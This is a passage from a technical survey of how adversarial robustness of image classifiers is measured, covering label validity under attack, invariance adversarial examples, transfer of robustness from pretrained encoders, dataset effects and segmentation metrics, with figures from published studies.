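A paired test's advantage depends on how much the models' failures overlap. If the models disagree on 300 images, split 160 to 140, the lead is still 2 points but the standard error is 1.7 points. Two percentages in a table don't show this overlap, so a paired test requires published results for each image.

A lead of one image is the smallest possible, so it isn't significant even when the models are compared image by image. On RobustBench's ImageNet list, the top model leads the second by six images out of 5,000. That lead would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the second model got no image right that the top model got wrong. If it got one such image right, the split would be seven to one, and two equally robust models would produce a split at least that uneven 7% of the time.

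Testing on more images reduces sampling error but not the error caused by a weak attack. If the distilled network's 72.3% accuracy under PGD came from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error would be less than half a percentage point, but the network's true robust accuracy would still be 0%.

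## Whether the original label still fits the attacked image

A stronger attack or a larger test set won't help if we compare the model's answers with the wrong labels. Robust accuracy uses the label that came with the original photograph, whatever the attacker then does to the picture. Labels can affect the score in four ways:

| What can vary | Example | Usual score | Other possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
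| The reference for the answer | The model calls a cat "dog" both before and after the attack | Wrong | Robust, if we compare with its first answer |
| The quality of the dataset label | A blurry picture has the label "cat", but most people and the model say "dog" | Wrong | Right, if we go by most people |
| What the image shows | The attack makes a horse look like a dog, and the model says "dog" | Wrong | Right, if we label the attacked image |
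| The list of labels | The attack changes the answer from "tabby cat" to "tiger cat" | Wrong | Right, if both count as "cat" |

### What the answer is compared with

Let $c$ be a function that gives the true label of any image, including an attacked one. A model can pass the test on a perturbation $\delta$ in three different senses:

$$f(x+\delta)=y\qquad\quad f(x+\delta)=f(x)\qquad\quad f(x+\delta)=c(x+\delta)$$

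Robust accuracy uses the dataset label $y$. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that Szegedy and colleagues instead used the model's own prediction $f(x)$, measuring robustness by the smallest perturbation that changes that prediction.

Comparing a model's answer under attack with its original prediction, instead of the label, can reverse a ranking because wrong answers that never change count as robust. In the first section's example, model A (90% clean accuracy) led model B (60%) by 45% to 40% in robust accuracy. But if no attack can change either model's initially wrong answers, B leads by 80% to 55%. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) rejects this criterion because a classifier that gives every image the same label would meet it perfectly.

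Scoring against the dataset label $y$ gives the same result as scoring against the true label $c(x+\delta)$ if the original image is labeled correctly and no permitted perturbation changes what the image shows, but either condition can fail.

### Wrong and disputed labels in the test set

For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images there is a second set of labels, CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each one. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used it to measure how well the official label fits. If a share $\eta_k$ of people choose class $k$, the label uncertainty of an image with official label $y$ is

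$$u = 1-\eta_y+\max_{k\neq y}\eta_k$$

If the official label is "cat" and 90% of people say "cat" and 10% "dog", the uncertainty is 0.2. An even split gives 1, and if everybody says "dog" it is 2. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. (The paper also puts some 400 images above 1.2, which can't be right if only about 200 are above 0.7.)

Robust models do badly on the uncertain images. When Zhang and Evans left out the 200 most uncertain images (2%), the robust accuracy of the network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled images rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, so the network had classified only about 30 of those 200 correctly under attack. The effect on a ranking is limited, though, because every model faces the same doubtful labels. Leaving out 200 images can change the gap between two models by at most about two points, which would require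 one model to get all 200 right and the other none.

Zhang and Evans also estimated how high robust accuracy could go. If a model mislabels a set of images, an attacker succeeds on every image within ε of that set. They therefore searched for the set that grows least when expanded by ε, among sets that contain at least 8% of all images and whose labels are about as uncertain as those of the images real models get wrong. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave a limit of about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The search was heuristic and may have missed a set that grows less, so the true limit could be higher. The limit also applies only to models that mislabel at least 8% of unmodified images, so it doesn't cover RobustBench's current leader, which mislabels 6.32%.

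### The leader's 2,629 failures

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained that leader, which correctly classified 7,371 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, then assigned one of the ten classes to each of the other 2,629 attacked images and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people later did the same for the unattacked versions.

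The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. The rest were too unclear to show any particular object. Dropping the invalid images raises the network's score:

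$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000}=73.71\%\qquad\qquad\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000-727}=79.49\%$$

On average, the three people gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. Assuming they would have done so for all of the other 7,371, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4 gave the original label for 1,160 of the 2,629, so its accuracy would be 85.31% under the same assumption. These figures don't measure how well people or GPT-4 would resist an attack aimed at them, because AutoAttack targeted the network.

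Bartoldson and colleagues had also fitted formulas that predict robustness from a network's size and the number and quality of its training images. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. This agrees with the human estimate, which suggests that invalid images set the limit, but the human estimate depends on an assumption about 7,371 images that nobody checked.

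Some of the 2,629 images were hard to label even before the attack. The network had already mislabelled 632 of them. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals too. The attack may therefore not account for all 727 invalid images.

### Why 79.5% is not the true score

This correction can only raise the score, because it removes only failures. Suppose 300 of the 7,371 successes are images that also no longer show the original object, although the network still gives the original label. Dropping them as well would give 7,071 out of 8,973, or 78.8%. If the images clearly show something else, we should count them as errors instead, which gives 7,071 out of 9,273, or 76.3%.

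An invalid attacked image also doesn't prove that the network is robust on the original. AutoAttack may have made a horse look like a dog, but another permitted perturbation might fool the network and leave an obvious horse. To rule that out, someone would have to attack the image again and accept only perturbations after which people still see a horse.

The share of invalid images probably differs between models too, because AutoAttack builds its perturbations against each network separately. Tiny changes with no recognizable pattern are enough to alter an ordinary network's prediction. A robust network resists those, so an attack has to change the shapes and textures that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made against robust networks fooled people more easily. If so, fixed labels lower the robust accuracy of strong models more than that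 of weak ones, and a correction would widen the gap between them without changing their order.

The order is less certain among the leaders. MeanSparse, second on RobustBench's list, is only 61 images behind the first network. If the same raters judged 804 of its failures invalid, compared with 727 of the leader's, MeanSparse would have the higher corrected score.

Deleting the leader's 727 images and testing every other model on the remaining 9,273 would be unfair, because the leader failed on all 727 and another model might not. Suppose another model also classifies 7,371 attacked images correctly, but 200 of them are among the deleted ones. The two models tie on the full test, but on the reduced test the leader scores 79.5% and the other model 77.3%. For a fair comparison, the same raters would have to examine each model's own attacked images.

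### Later studies with human raters

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a small demonstration during a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university. The audience saw two attacked images with a short list of possible classes. Most of them took a house for a road, as the model did, and a sea for a mountain. Two images are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and a short list makes it easier for people to agree with the model.

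Other attacks leave the subject clear. For *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), three annotators each labelled 5,400 generated images in which a second element, the "carrier", was meant to carry the attack. They chose between the real subject, the attacker's target and two other classes, and picked the real subject more than 99.7% of the time. An attacker can therefore preserve the subject by design, but we can't infer from this how often AutoAttack produces invalid images, because these images were not small perturbations of photographs.

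*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to replace the human raters with a robust network. The researchers took four robust ImageNet networks and, for each pair, used an image generator to make pictures that the two networks labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

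Each network matched the participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two networks always disagree and each participant has to side with one of them. The experiment also shows that no network did clearly better than the others, although their robust accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. A fairer test used 17 other networks from RobustBench that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

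### Images that change for people but not for the model

The unexamined successes matter because a model can be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small perturbations that change what people see in an image but not the model's answer. Robust accuracy counts every one of these "invariance adversarial examples" as a success.

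They used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. Their ℓ∞ attack doesn't need to know anything about the model:

1. Take a test image, such as a 3, and choose a different digit as the target, such as a 5.
2. Rotate, shift and resize the training images of 5s slightly, and find one that lies close to the 3.
3. Move each pixel of the 3 toward that 5, as far as the budget allows.
4. Show the result to people. The attack succeeds if at least 70% of them agree on a new label.

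Forty people judged the images. The automatic attack changed the label of 21% of the digits at a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 37% at 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand within the same limits, which changed the label of 26% at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

The next table compares the usual robust accuracy with how often each model gave the new human label on images whose label had changed. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that model what each digit looks like.

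| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | New label at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | New label at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The undefended network ranks last by robust accuracy and first by agreement with people. That doesn't make it the most robust model, because a test that used the true label of every attacked image would count both kinds of failure, and ordinary attacks already bring this network to 0%. The table shows that at these budgets robust accuracy partly rewards a model for ignoring changes it should notice. The numbers come from small sets of images, so the smaller differences in agreement mean little.

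Certified accuracy has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is still correct, but it concerns the original labels, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if we define robust accuracy by those labels.

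A budget of 0.4 is about 102/255, far above anything RobustBench uses for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and 16/255 was enough to make a cat look like a shower curtain. None of these studies includes a count of invariance examples for the leading CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, took the idea much further. He attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ℓ2 perturbations of size 16, 32 times RobustBench's budget, while keeping its answer correct. The network still gave every image its original label with almost full confidence, but a second network classified only 48.5% of them correctly. A pilot with five people also found a large gap between people and the model. Random noise of the same size lowered the second network's accuracy even more, so the perturbation's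 size alone may explain the drop. Adversarial training didn't stop the attack, and models' resistance to it barely correlated with their ordinary robust accuracy.

### A training error that lets the label change

Pang and colleagues think that the usual definition of robust error also makes training worse. Adversarial training asks the model to give the same probabilities at every point near an image. But the right probabilities can change as the image changes, even if the most likely label doesn't. They propose the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model with the true probabilities at the attacked image $x'$:

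$$\text{usual error}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

$$\text{SCORE}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\right)\right]$$

Here $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the model's. Suppose a picture is 90% likely to be a cat and 10% likely to be a dog, and a permitted change shifts these probabilities to 60% and 40%. A model that gives exactly the true probabilities for both images is as good as any model could be. Its usual error at the changed image is 0.23, while its error under SCORE is 0.

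Nobody knows the true label probabilities for an attacked photograph, so Pang and colleagues can't compute SCORE directly. They prove that if we replace the KL divergence with a distance metric, SCORE differs from the usual error by at most a constant that depends only on the data. This led them to train with squared error. For a large CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy rose from 86.94% to 88.57%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.58% to 63.74%.

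Pang and colleagues did not change how they test models. In the example above, "cat" is the more likely label both before and after the perturbation, so a test that looks only at labels gives the same result under either definition. They assume that the most likely label stays the same under every permitted perturbation, but the 727 invalid images are evidence that at 8/255 it sometimes changes.

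### Chest X-rays with several diseases

Unlike a CIFAR-10 picture, which has one official label, an X-ray can show several diseases at once, and radiologists may disagree about them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) therefore scored models by their top $k$ diseases. If two of a model's three most probable diseases are among the three in the reference, its top-3 accuracy on that image is 2/3.

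They attacked six networks with the same design, each trained on a different collection of X-rays, using 25 steps of PGD at 1/255. The test images came from the NIH collection:

| Training data | Top-1 robust accuracy | Top-3 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78% | 21.41% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 21.16% |
| NIH, PadChest and CheXpert together | 4.78% | 32.12% |
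| CheXpert | 1.62% | 6.28% |

The NIH network ranks first by top-1 accuracy and fourth by top-3. When Ghamizi and colleagues also used attacks built on the other networks and averaged the results, the network trained on three collections ranked first instead.

They then tried an attack that pushes the model toward diseases that rarely occur together with its first diagnosis, since such mistakes could be more dangerous. When the attack used squared error as its loss, a different network did best on each of four measures. The network trained on three collections had the highest top-1 accuracy, PadChest the highest top-3 accuracy, RSNA the smallest squared error, and NIH the lowest risk of naming an improbable disease. RSNA's top-1 and top-3 accuracies were both 0%. A model can have a small squared error and still rank the diseases in completely the wrong order if it gives many of them similar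 probabilities.

The exact order of these networks isn't reliable. Top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew, which wouldn't happen with a good attack, and Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few. The top-3 score is also not fully defined. If an X-ray has only one labelled disease, absent diseases fill the other two places in the reference, and the formula doesn't specify which ones. Despite these problems, a hospital that needs the main diagnosis and one that needs a shortlist for a radiologist could reasonably choose different models.

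### Reasons to keep the original label

The best argument for a fixed label is that anyone can repeat the test. A program just compares the model's answers with a published list. The 727 invalid images depend on four raters and on the rule for combining their answers. The human raters also belonged to the team that had trained the model. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in a public quiz so that others could check, but a ranking would need new judgements for every model and every new attack. It would also give researchers a way to explain away their own models' failures. (Tests of language models can't avoid such judgements, because a written response has no single correct label.)

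A smaller budget also reduces the problem, because it only removes perturbations, but it makes the test weaker. In the MNIST study, lowering the budget from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced the success rate of hand-made label changes from 88% to 26%.

No single budget suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, since we could then label any image by comparing it with one example of each class. With an ordinary norm, a budget small enough to preserve the label of an ambiguous image will barely test the model on a clear one.

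Researchers could keep the fixed label for the ranking and have independent people check a random sample of each model's attacked images, including those counted as correct, without knowing which model they came from. If they found no invalid images among 500 that the top-ranked model got right, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of the 7,371 images it got right, or about 44, were invalid.

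## Whether robustness on one task predicts robustness on another

Even with a strong attack and correct labels, robust accuracy measures the robustness of one classifier on one task. A developer who downloads an encoder with high robust accuracy on ImageNet wants to know whether a different classifier built on it will also be robust.

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether robustness on one task predicts robustness on another. They used two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze every layer except the last and trained linear probes for three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets). Then they repeated the experiment with full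 fine-tuning.

| Task | Encoder | Probe, clean | Probe, robust | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 92.4% | 15.8% | 98.6% | 38.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 | 84% | 56.2% | 95.1% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet | 87.2% | 0% | 95.7% | 63.5% |
| Intel Image | CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 90.1% | 7.5% |
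| Intel Image | ImageNet | 91.2% | 85.3% | 93.9% | 85.8% |

With probes, the ImageNet encoder has the higher robust accuracy on Intel Image but a much lower one on the other two tasks. After fine-tuning, it has the higher robust accuracy on all three.

### Unequal budgets and enlarged pictures

But the two encoders faced different tests. Nern and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255 against the CIFAR-100 encoder but only 1/255 against the ImageNet encoder. The ImageNet encoder takes images of 256 by 256 pixels as input, so a CIFAR-10 image grows from 3,072 values to 196,608, and each original pixel becomes a block of 64 pixels. Nern and colleagues chose the smaller budget because of these blocks.

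Moving every value by the full budget gives a change of the same ℓ2 size, 1.74, in both cases, but each attacker can make changes the other can't. On the small picture, the attacker can shift a whole pixel by 8 brightness steps. On the enlarged one, the attacker can shift it by only 1 step but can also add fine patterns within the area of an original pixel. The networks also differ in architecture and size, with about 46 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and 66 million for ImageNet.

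Neither the ImageNet encoder's higher score on Intel Image (85.3% against 56.8%) nor its lower score on CIFAR-10 is good evidence of which encoder is more robust. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images only to 128 by 128 pixels, the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, well above the other encoder's 42.2%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Which encoder scores higher on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on how much the images are enlarged.

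Comparisons within one encoder are much more reliable, because the budget and image size stay the same. With probes, the ImageNet encoder's robust accuracy ranges from 85.3% on one task to 0% on another. Fine-tuning lowered the CIFAR-100 encoder's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 38 points and raised the ImageNet encoder's by 23. The encoders' original RobustBench scores do not predict these differences.

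### How far the features move

Nern and colleagues' adversarial sensitivity (AS) score is the average distance that an attack can move an encoder's features. If $g(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, then

$$\text{AS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

A tester can estimate this distance with PGD on unlabelled images before training any probe. Unlike breakaway risk and overlap risk, it depends on the scale of the features, so the useful comparison is between two sets of images with the same encoder, usually the pretraining images and the new task's images.

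Two theorems connect this movement to the probe's robustness. A probe computes its logits as $z(x)=Wg(x)$, where row $W_k$ of the matrix holds the weights for class $k$. Suppose the loss can never change by more than $C$ times the largest change in any logit. Then, on any set of images,

$$\text{average rise in loss under attack}\;\le\; C\,\max_k\|W_k\|_2\cdot\text{AS}$$

The proof first uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that a logit changes by at most the length of its weight vector times the distance the features move. The loss then changes by at most $C$ times as much. For cross-entropy, $C$ is 2 because an attack can lower the correct logit and raise the others at the same time. The full theorem adds a sampling term, $C_2\sqrt{\ln(2/\rho)/(2n)}$, to extend the result from $n$ test images to all images from the same source. Here $C_2$ is the largest possible loss and $\rho$ is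 the accepted chance of error. With 10,000 images, a largest possible loss of 10 and a 5% chance of error, this term is about 0.14.

This limit is valid but far too high. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the longest weight vector has length 4.4 and the AS score is 0.98, so an attack could raise the loss by at most 8.6. The measured rise was 0.74. For the ImageNet encoder on Intel Image, the limit is 7.7 and the measured rise was 0.14. The two limits are similar, although the first attack raised the loss five times as much as the second.

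The limit gives a reason to keep the probe's weights small. Penalizing large weights reduced the rise in loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.74 to 0.46 for the CIFAR-100 encoder. But a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean higher robust accuracy, because scaling down the logits can reduce the rise without changing the predicted labels.

The second theorem concerns labels. Let $y$ be the class that the probe predicts for $x$. No permitted perturbation changes the prediction if, for every such perturbation,

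$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2<\min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y(x)-z_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the image's features to the nearest decision boundary. An attack changes the gap between logits $y$ and $j$ by the dot product of $W_y-W_j$ and the movement of the features. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this change is at most the length of $W_y-W_j$ times the distance the features move. If the gap is 3 and $W_y-W_j$ has length 2, the features can move any distance less than 1.5 without changing which of the two logits is larger.

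The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because features can move far parallel to a boundary without getting closer to it. The next table shows how many images meet the condition and how many stay correct under attack.

| Encoder | Images | AS score | Images that meet the condition | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 26.3% | 56.8% |
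| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 10.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 56.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 0.1% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |

(Another table in the paper gives 11.3%, 27.1% and 4.6% for the first three shares.) Every image that met the condition survived the attack. But PGD may underestimate how far the features can move, so meeting the measured condition does not guarantee robustness.

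The CIFAR-100 encoder has an AS score of 1.0 on its own pretraining images, and the ImageNet encoder has a score of 1.27 on its own. The ImageNet encoder's score is about 12 times as high on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST, the two tasks on which its probes failed. A more controlled test kept the encoder, image size and budget fixed and corrupted the CIFAR-100 pictures. The strongest noise raised the score from 0.835 to 0.949 and lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 40.9%. The strongest blur raised the score to 1.195 and lowered robust accuracy to 35.5%.

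The score is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, though, because a small change in it can accompany a large change in robust accuracy. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 pixels instead of 256 lowered the score only from 15.7 to 12.7 but more than tripled robust accuracy.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so an AS score measured beforehand no longer applies. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 raised its score from 0.98 to 8.93. Its clean accuracy rose by 23 points, but it lost almost all of its robustness. The training used ordinary images, so it favored any feature that helped with them, even one that an attack could easily change. The ImageNet encoder's features were very unstable on Fashion-MNIST, and fine-tuning lowered its score from 53.2 to 9.0. Training a probe before fine-tuning lowered the score to 5.1, with 73.9% robust accuracy.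 Both theorems still hold after fine-tuning, but only with the new features and weights.

Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before transfer may indicate that fine-tuning will preserve more robustness than a probe would. Their results fit this, but cover only two encoders and three tasks.

Çağatan and colleagues studied the same question with eight ImageNet encoders, none of them adversarially trained. For each encoder, they compared the share of accuracy that attacks removed on ImageNet with the share removed on other classification tasks. For attacks designed for each image, the rank correlation was 0.79 with linear probes but 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, which use one pattern for every image, it was 0.83 with probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning. They infer that fine-tuning changes a network's vulnerability to image-specific attacks but leaves its vulnerability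 to universal ones largely unchanged.

Eight encoders are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The approximate 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.12, and from about 0.2 to nearly 1 for the correlation of 0.79, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

In one of their smaller tests, which used FGSM on CIFAR-10, the most and least accurate of eight encoders swapped places after fine-tuning. With a probe, the supervised encoder was the most accurate (42.8%) and SwAV, a self-supervised encoder, was the least accurate (19.4%). After fine-tuning, SwAV was the most accurate (79.9%) and the supervised encoder was the least accurate (62.3%). FGSM is a weak attack and these networks had no defence, so a stronger attack might well have reduced the accuracy of both to near zero.

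Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a similar divide between frozen and fine-tuned encoders, but they tested 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, rather than worst-case changes chosen by an attacker. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to resist corruption, and a Swin Transformer without such training. With frozen encoders, much of the robustness remained. On an object detection task with noisy images, the ordinary network lost 36% of its performance and the better of the two specially trained networks lost 16%.

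That network was also the most robust of the four on corrupted ImageNet images. But after full fine-tuning, the Swin Transformer lost less performance than that network on both detection and segmentation, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the least on CIFAR-10. Yamada and Otani think that robustness from an architecture survives fine-tuning better than robustness stored in the weights. They tested only one transformer and one type of convolutional network, so their results make this plausible but don't establish it.

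They also fine-tuned four adversarially trained networks and concluded that adversarial training doesn't help robustness transfer. The network trained against the smallest attacks lost the least performance on corrupted ImageNet but the most on detection and segmentation. This could equally support the opposite conclusion, because the networks trained against larger attacks lost a smaller share of their performance on the new tasks, although they also had less to lose.

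The share of precision that a detector loses on corrupted pictures can mislead, just as an attack success rate can. In another of Yamada and Otani's experiments, adding corrupted pictures during fine-tuning reduced this share from 22.3% to 21.2%, but the detector's precision on corrupted pictures also fell, from 28.3 to 24.8. The share fell only because precision on clean pictures fell even more, from 36.4 to 31.5.

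### Where robustness does carry over

The ImageNet encoder's robustness transferred well to Intel Image. At 1/255, its probe had 91.2% clean accuracy and 85.3% robust accuracy, and neither form of fine-tuning did any harm. Both datasets contain photographs, and the enlargement from 150 to 256 pixels is modest. The CIFAR-100 encoder also kept 42% to 57% robust accuracy on three new tasks with only a linear probe.

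In another experiment, Nern and colleagues changed the task but kept the same images. They trained a small network to estimate the orientation of simple shapes, then used a probe on its features to estimate each shape's size and position. An attack raised the error on the three new tasks by 0.02 to 0.10 with adversarial pretraining and by 2.02 to 3.32 with ordinary pretraining, after dividing by the size of the probe's weights. Most of the protection carried over, even though the adversarial training had only involved orientation.

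A simple kind of transformer can learn a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that such a model reaches optimal robustness on unseen tasks after adversarial pretraining, but not after ordinary pretraining, even with unlimited data. However, adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy, and the proof assumes the data are bell-shaped clusters of points, which are much simpler than photographs.

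*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports accuracy on unmodified images, so its results don't show that robustness transfers, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. It found that adversarially trained encoders matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks. With a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, for example, the adversarially trained encoder reached 95.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 81.3%. This shows that the features are useful for other tasks, but an attack could still break the resulting classifiers.

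The best training budget for CIFAR-10 was 3.0 in ℓ2, while most of the other datasets did best with budgets about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspect that resizing explains the difference, because enlarging a small picture spreads its details over many pixels and lets an encoder ignore small changes without losing anything important.

### The same labels with different pictures

Robust accuracy can change dramatically even if the task stays the same and only the style of the pictures changes. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made several versions of CIFAR-10 by pushing every colour value $x$ toward 0 or 1:

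$$\hat x=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

At $p=2$ the picture is unchanged. At $p=8$, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 and a value of 0.4 becomes 0.17, which makes the picture look harsher but leaves the object easy to recognise. They trained new networks on each version and tested each network on the version it was trained on, using PGD at 8/255.

| Version | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
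|---|---|---|---|
| Original ($p=2$) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| $p=4$ | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| $p=8$ | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| $p=16$ | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

All four versions are about equally easy for an ordinary network, but robust accuracy nearly doubles from the first to the last. So robust accuracies of 79% on one dataset and 43% on another may be little help in judging which training method was better.

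The ranking of two models can also change. On the original pictures, a narrow adversarially trained network beat one four times as wide by 45.5% to 43.2%. At $p=4$, the wide network led by 64.0% to 60.4%. These results come from single training runs, so a repeat could shrink either gap.

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that pixel values near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room, because a pixel can't be darker than black or lighter than white. But letting the attack go beyond those limits made almost no difference to the CIFAR-10 results. The second was that more extreme pixel values put pictures of different classes farther apart, which should help a robust classifier. They tested this by scaling versions of the MNIST digits so that the classes were equally far apart on average. Accuracy under attack still ranged from 89.6% to 98.5%, so distance can't be the whole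 explanation.

A model trained on a harder dataset is not necessarily less robust. With ordinary training, accuracy was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 88.3% on a version that showed only the outlines of the clothes. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was 65.3% on the full pictures and 86.6% on the outlines.

Robust accuracy also depends on the task, even when the pictures are identical. Suppose every picture consists of 3,072 random values, spread evenly between 0 and 1. One classifier has to decide whether the first value is above 0.5, and another whether the average of all the values is above 0.5. Both can be perfect on clean pictures. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can fool the first classifier only if the first value is within 8/255 of 0.5, so its robust accuracy is about 94%. But the same attacker can shift the average by nearly 8/255, and the average of so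 many random values almost always lies closer to 0.5 than that. The second classifier's robust accuracy is therefore practically zero, and a formula by Ding and colleagues gives an upper limit of about 8%.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tried something similar with real networks. They blended each CIFAR-10 picture with a handwritten digit, then trained some networks to name the object and others to name the digit. They report that the kind of picture and the task both affected robustness, and that the effect of pretraining on another task only sometimes carried over. They attacked the networks only with FGSM and used no adversarial training, so their experiment can't show how encoders trained to be robust would behave.

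### Segmentation and detection

Image classification has one obvious way to count errors, but segmentation has several. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label. Intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to that class, divided by the number that either the model or the correct answer assigns to it. mIoU is the mean IoU over classes. A tester can compute mIoU on the pooled pixels of the whole test set, or compute it for each image and average the results.

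Suppose two test images of 1,000 pixels each show only a road and one pedestrian. The pedestrian covers 500 pixels in the first image and 50 in the second. Under attack, model A misses the small pedestrian entirely and gets everything else right. Model B mistakes 100 pixels of the large pedestrian for road.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| mIoU, pooled over the test set | 93.8% | 87.7% |
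| mIoU, averaged over images | 73.8% | 90.8% |

A is ahead on two of the measures, but I would rather use B in a car. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports that pixel accuracy and pooled mIoU do hide failures on small objects in practice. For an adversarially trained model, the two kinds of mIoU differed noticeably under attack.

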